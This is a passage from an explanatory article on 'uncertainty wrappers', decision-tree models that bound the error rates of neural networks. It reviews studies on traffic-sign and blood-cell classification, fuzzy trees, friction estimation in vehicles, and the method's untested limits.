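| Highest estimate of any frame | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Lowest estimate of any frame | 0.0481 | 0.0002 |
| Wrapper with the four added factors | 0.0356 | 0 |

A constant estimate equal to the average error rate would score 0.0526. The current frame's estimate, which uses only the image conditions, was barely better. Most of the wrapper's ability to tell safe votes from risky ones came from the network's earlier answers. Two factors, agreement and total certainty, were enough for the full improvement. For 65.9% of cases, the wrapper could give a bound of 0.72% at 99.9% confidence.

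That confidence level assumes independent images, but all the images used for the bounds showed the same 392 physical signs, each in 28 simulated settings and ten frames. If the network always got either all or none of a sign's images right, even a test without mistakes could not support an error bound below 1.7%. The real dependence must be weaker, because the weather differed between settings, and the wrapper was not overconfident on 392 other signs. Still, the 99.9% confidence level probably overstates how strong the guarantee is.

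Combining the two kinds of estimate also has drawbacks. A sticker that manipulates the network's score or answers can then also lower the wrapper's bound, and the tree becomes harder to review.

### Blood cells

The most detailed test outside road traffic concerns flow cytometry, a technique that passes blood cells through laser beams one at a time and records the light signals. Specialists normally identify the cell types by drawing boundaries in plots of these signals. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* describes how researchers at two Fraunhofer institutes trained small neural networks to identify the cell types and built a wrapper for each network.

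The data came from 100 healthy donors, with about 65,000 measured events each. The researchers used 33 donors to build the trees, 33 for the bounds and 34 for the test, which included 2,423,134 events. They set the confidence level at 99% and removed leaves with fewer than 200 events for lymphocytes (a group of white blood cells) or fewer than 50 for lymphocyte subtypes.

The factors included the strength of the light signals and how densely similar events clustered together. The wrappers did better when they also took into account whether the network had identified an event as the target cell type. The table shows the results for lymphocytes and for natural killer cells, the subtype with the highest Brier scores:

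| | Lymphocytes | Natural killer cells |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score of a constant estimate | 0.00468 | 0.00656 |
| Brier score of the simplest wrapper | 0.00311 | 0.00511 |
| Brier score of the best wrapper | 0.00255 | 0.00429 |
| Unreliability of the best wrapper | 0.00012 | 0.00055 |
| Part due to overconfidence | 0.00006 | 0.00024 |

These wrappers separated right answers from wrong ones much better than a constant estimate would. Their overconfidence was small in absolute terms, but so were the networks' error rates, at about half a percent. Overconfidence made up roughly half of the unreliability, whereas bounds at a 99% confidence level should nearly always err on the side of caution. In the pedestrian study, Gerber and colleagues used a 99.99% level, and overconfidence made up only about a thousandth of the wrapper's unreliability.

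The likely cause is that events from the same blood sample are not independent. The researchers suspected this, and added that collecting independent events would take an unrealistic number of samples. The bounds are based on more than two million events, but those events came from only 33 people. In the extreme case where each person's events were either all right or all wrong, 33 people without a mistake would support a bound no tighter than 13%.

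The researchers also used the estimates for single events to calculate a range for each cell type's share of the sample. Suppose a network labels 1,000 of 5,000 events as lymphocytes, each with an uncertainty of 2%, and the other 4,000 as something else, each with an uncertainty of 1%. At least 980 of the first group should be lymphocytes, and up to 40 of the others might be too. The range for lymphocytes is therefore 980 to 1,040 events, or 19.6% to 20.8% of the sample. In the test, the range was usually wider where the network's count was visibly wrong, and it often but not always included the true share.

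Plots with the uncertain events in darker colours gave hints about the causes. The researchers discussed three samples of natural killer cells:

- **Sample 26.** The network disagreed with the specialists' boundaries, and the dark area marked the disputed events. On inspection, the boundaries were less accurate than the network, so a user could accept its result.
- **Sample 28.** Two groups of cells overlapped, and no redrawing of boundaries could have separated them well. A new blood sample or different markers would have been necessary.
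- **Sample 18.** The network was wrong. The wrapper highlighted the right cluster but missed some of the uncertain events, and its range for the whole sample was too narrow.

These cases each call for a different response, and a single percentage could not have distinguished them. But the researchers chose and interpreted the examples themselves, and they had the specialists' boundaries for comparison. They did not test whether clinicians would reach the same conclusions from new plots, which usually come without such boundaries.

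### Jumps at the boundaries of a tree

A decision tree puts every input into exactly one leaf, so a tiny change in one factor can change the estimate sharply. In an example by Gerber and colleagues, the uncertainty is 16% for a pedestrian 11.450 metres away and 43% for one 11.451 metres away, with everything else unchanged. Both figures can be correct as averages for their leaves, but an engineer would not believe that one millimetre makes such a difference.

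A fuzzy decision tree smooths the jump by assigning an input to several leaves in part. In another of their examples, a pedestrian at 8.76 metres belongs half to a leaf with an uncertainty of 38%, and a quarter each to leaves with 8% and 24%. The estimate is the weighted average:

0.5 · 0.38 + 0.25 · 0.08 + 0.25 · 0.24 = 0.27

To check this figure, an expert has to look at three leaves instead of one, or as many as 256 in a tree with eight levels. The average also loses part of its statistical meaning, because each leaf's bound applies to a group of cases whose mistakes were counted, and there is no such count for this mixture.

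Gerber and colleagues compared the ordinary tree with five smoother methods on about 400,000 simulated cases of pedestrian detection. The results for four of the six methods were:

| Method | Brier score | Unreliability | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree | 0.122 | 0.001 | 0.0000007 |
| Random forest (average of many trees) | 0.119 | 0.113 | 0.059 |
| Fuzzy tree | 0.136 | 0.123 | 0.076 |
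| Soft tree (gradual splits) | 0.162 | 0.162 | 0.107 |

They concluded that smoothing leads to overconfident estimates. The total Brier scores do support the view that smoothing makes estimates worse, since only the random forest improved on the ordinary tree, and only slightly. The other two columns are less convincing, because the usual way of splitting the Brier score counts all of it as unreliability when almost every case has its own estimate. The soft tree's figures fit this pattern almost exactly. A fair comparison would first sort the smoother estimates into bins.

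*Ternary Decision Trees with Locally-Adaptive Uncertainty Zones* (2026) proposes a more limited change to decision trees in general. The method places an uncertainty zone around each threshold and calculates its width separately for every split. Cases outside the zone still follow a single branch, so most of the tree could stay easy to read.

### Acting on a bound

*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) examines how a vehicle could use such estimates. In its example, a car follows another closely, and a model estimates how well the leading car's tyres grip the road.

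The dangerous mistake is to underestimate the friction coefficient. At 20 metres a second, a car needs about 25 metres to stop if the coefficient is 0.8, and about 51 metres if it is 0.4. If the true value is 0.8 but the model gives 0.4, the car behind will follow too closely because it underestimates how abruptly the car in front can stop. The uncertainty estimate therefore has to refer specifically to underestimates of friction, not to errors in general.

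A simple supervisor replaces the model's output with the worst-case value if the uncertainty exceeds a fixed limit. Another design takes a range of friction values, each with its own uncertainty, and selects one that is cautious enough. Either design can vary the limit with the situation, for example by loosening it at low speed, where a collision would do less harm.

A softmax score could feed the same supervisor. But if the error estimates are too low, the actual error rate could exceed 1% even when the supervisor accepts only answers with an estimated error below 1%. A wrapper's confidence level addresses this risk, provided its assumptions hold.

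### Tests by other groups

Kläs, one of the wrapper's inventors, co-authored every study of it described here, and the inventors chose the tasks, factors and comparisons. *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* reports that his institute, Fraunhofer IESE, has also applied the method to an existing component from the engineering company IAV. The inventors' involvement doesn't make the results wrong, and they did publish unfavourable ones, including the worse Brier score in 2021.

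Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, use readable rules to link driving conditions to mistakes. One rule predicts no mistake for a group of conditions whose typical example is a city street in the daytime, with clear weather and a certain image contrast. On the driving data they evaluated, their monitor improved safety more than existing monitors did, while keeping the system available.

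They estimate the error rate γ in each group from n cases and add a margin for chance:

margin = z · √(γ(1 − γ) / n)

where z is about 2.58 for a confidence level of 99%. This common approximation breaks down where mistakes are rare. For 200 cases without a mistake, the margin is zero, whereas the Clopper-Pearson method gives a bound of 2.3%. Safe driving conditions are the ones where few mistakes turn up in testing, so the formula is least reliable for the groups that matter most in a safety argument.

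Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026), in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, tested a different kind of wrapper, SPROUT, on 35 data sets with more than 20 classifiers. SPROUT combines several uncertainty measures to decide whether to accept or reject each answer. It rejected a significant portion of the mistakes, and in some cases all of them.

This is much broader evidence than the wrapper studies provide that outside monitoring can work. But a monitor that rejects everything also catches every mistake, so the share of right answers a monitor rejects matters just as much. SPROUT also outputs only a yes or no, without an error rate that an expert could compare with the conditions.

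### What a wrapper can miss

A wrapper distinguishes only the conditions that its engineers thought of and could measure. Suppose one sign in a hundred has graffiti on it, the network misreads 30% of these signs, and graffiti is not among the factors. If these signs are spread evenly over the leaves, they add about 0.3 percentage points to each leaf's error rate. Each bound remains correct for its leaf as a whole, but the wrapper may report a bound of 1% for a sign with graffiti when the true risk is 30%. The network's own score might have dropped for such a sign, which is a good reason to include the score as a factor despite the loss of readability.

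The scope check has had the least testing. The blood-cell study and the traffic sign study that used series of images both left it out because all their samples came from the intended use. Satellite coordinates easily show that a car is in the wrong country, but no equally simple signal shows that a hospital's patients or equipment have changed. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* discusses statistical distance measures for judging whether a component is still operating in a suitable context. A wrapper that relies on these measures faces the same problem as any other method for recognising unfamiliar inputs.

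There is also little evidence that experts can review the trees. Gerber and colleagues judged interpretability by how many paths a reader would have to follow, rather than by asking readers to find faults. An ordinary tree does well on this measure because each estimate has a single path. But the tree in the traffic sign study could have up to eight levels, and so up to 256 leaves, before the researchers merged the small ones. A traffic engineer can easily check one path through such a tree, but noticing that graffiti is missing from every path is harder, and these studies did not test whether experts can do it.
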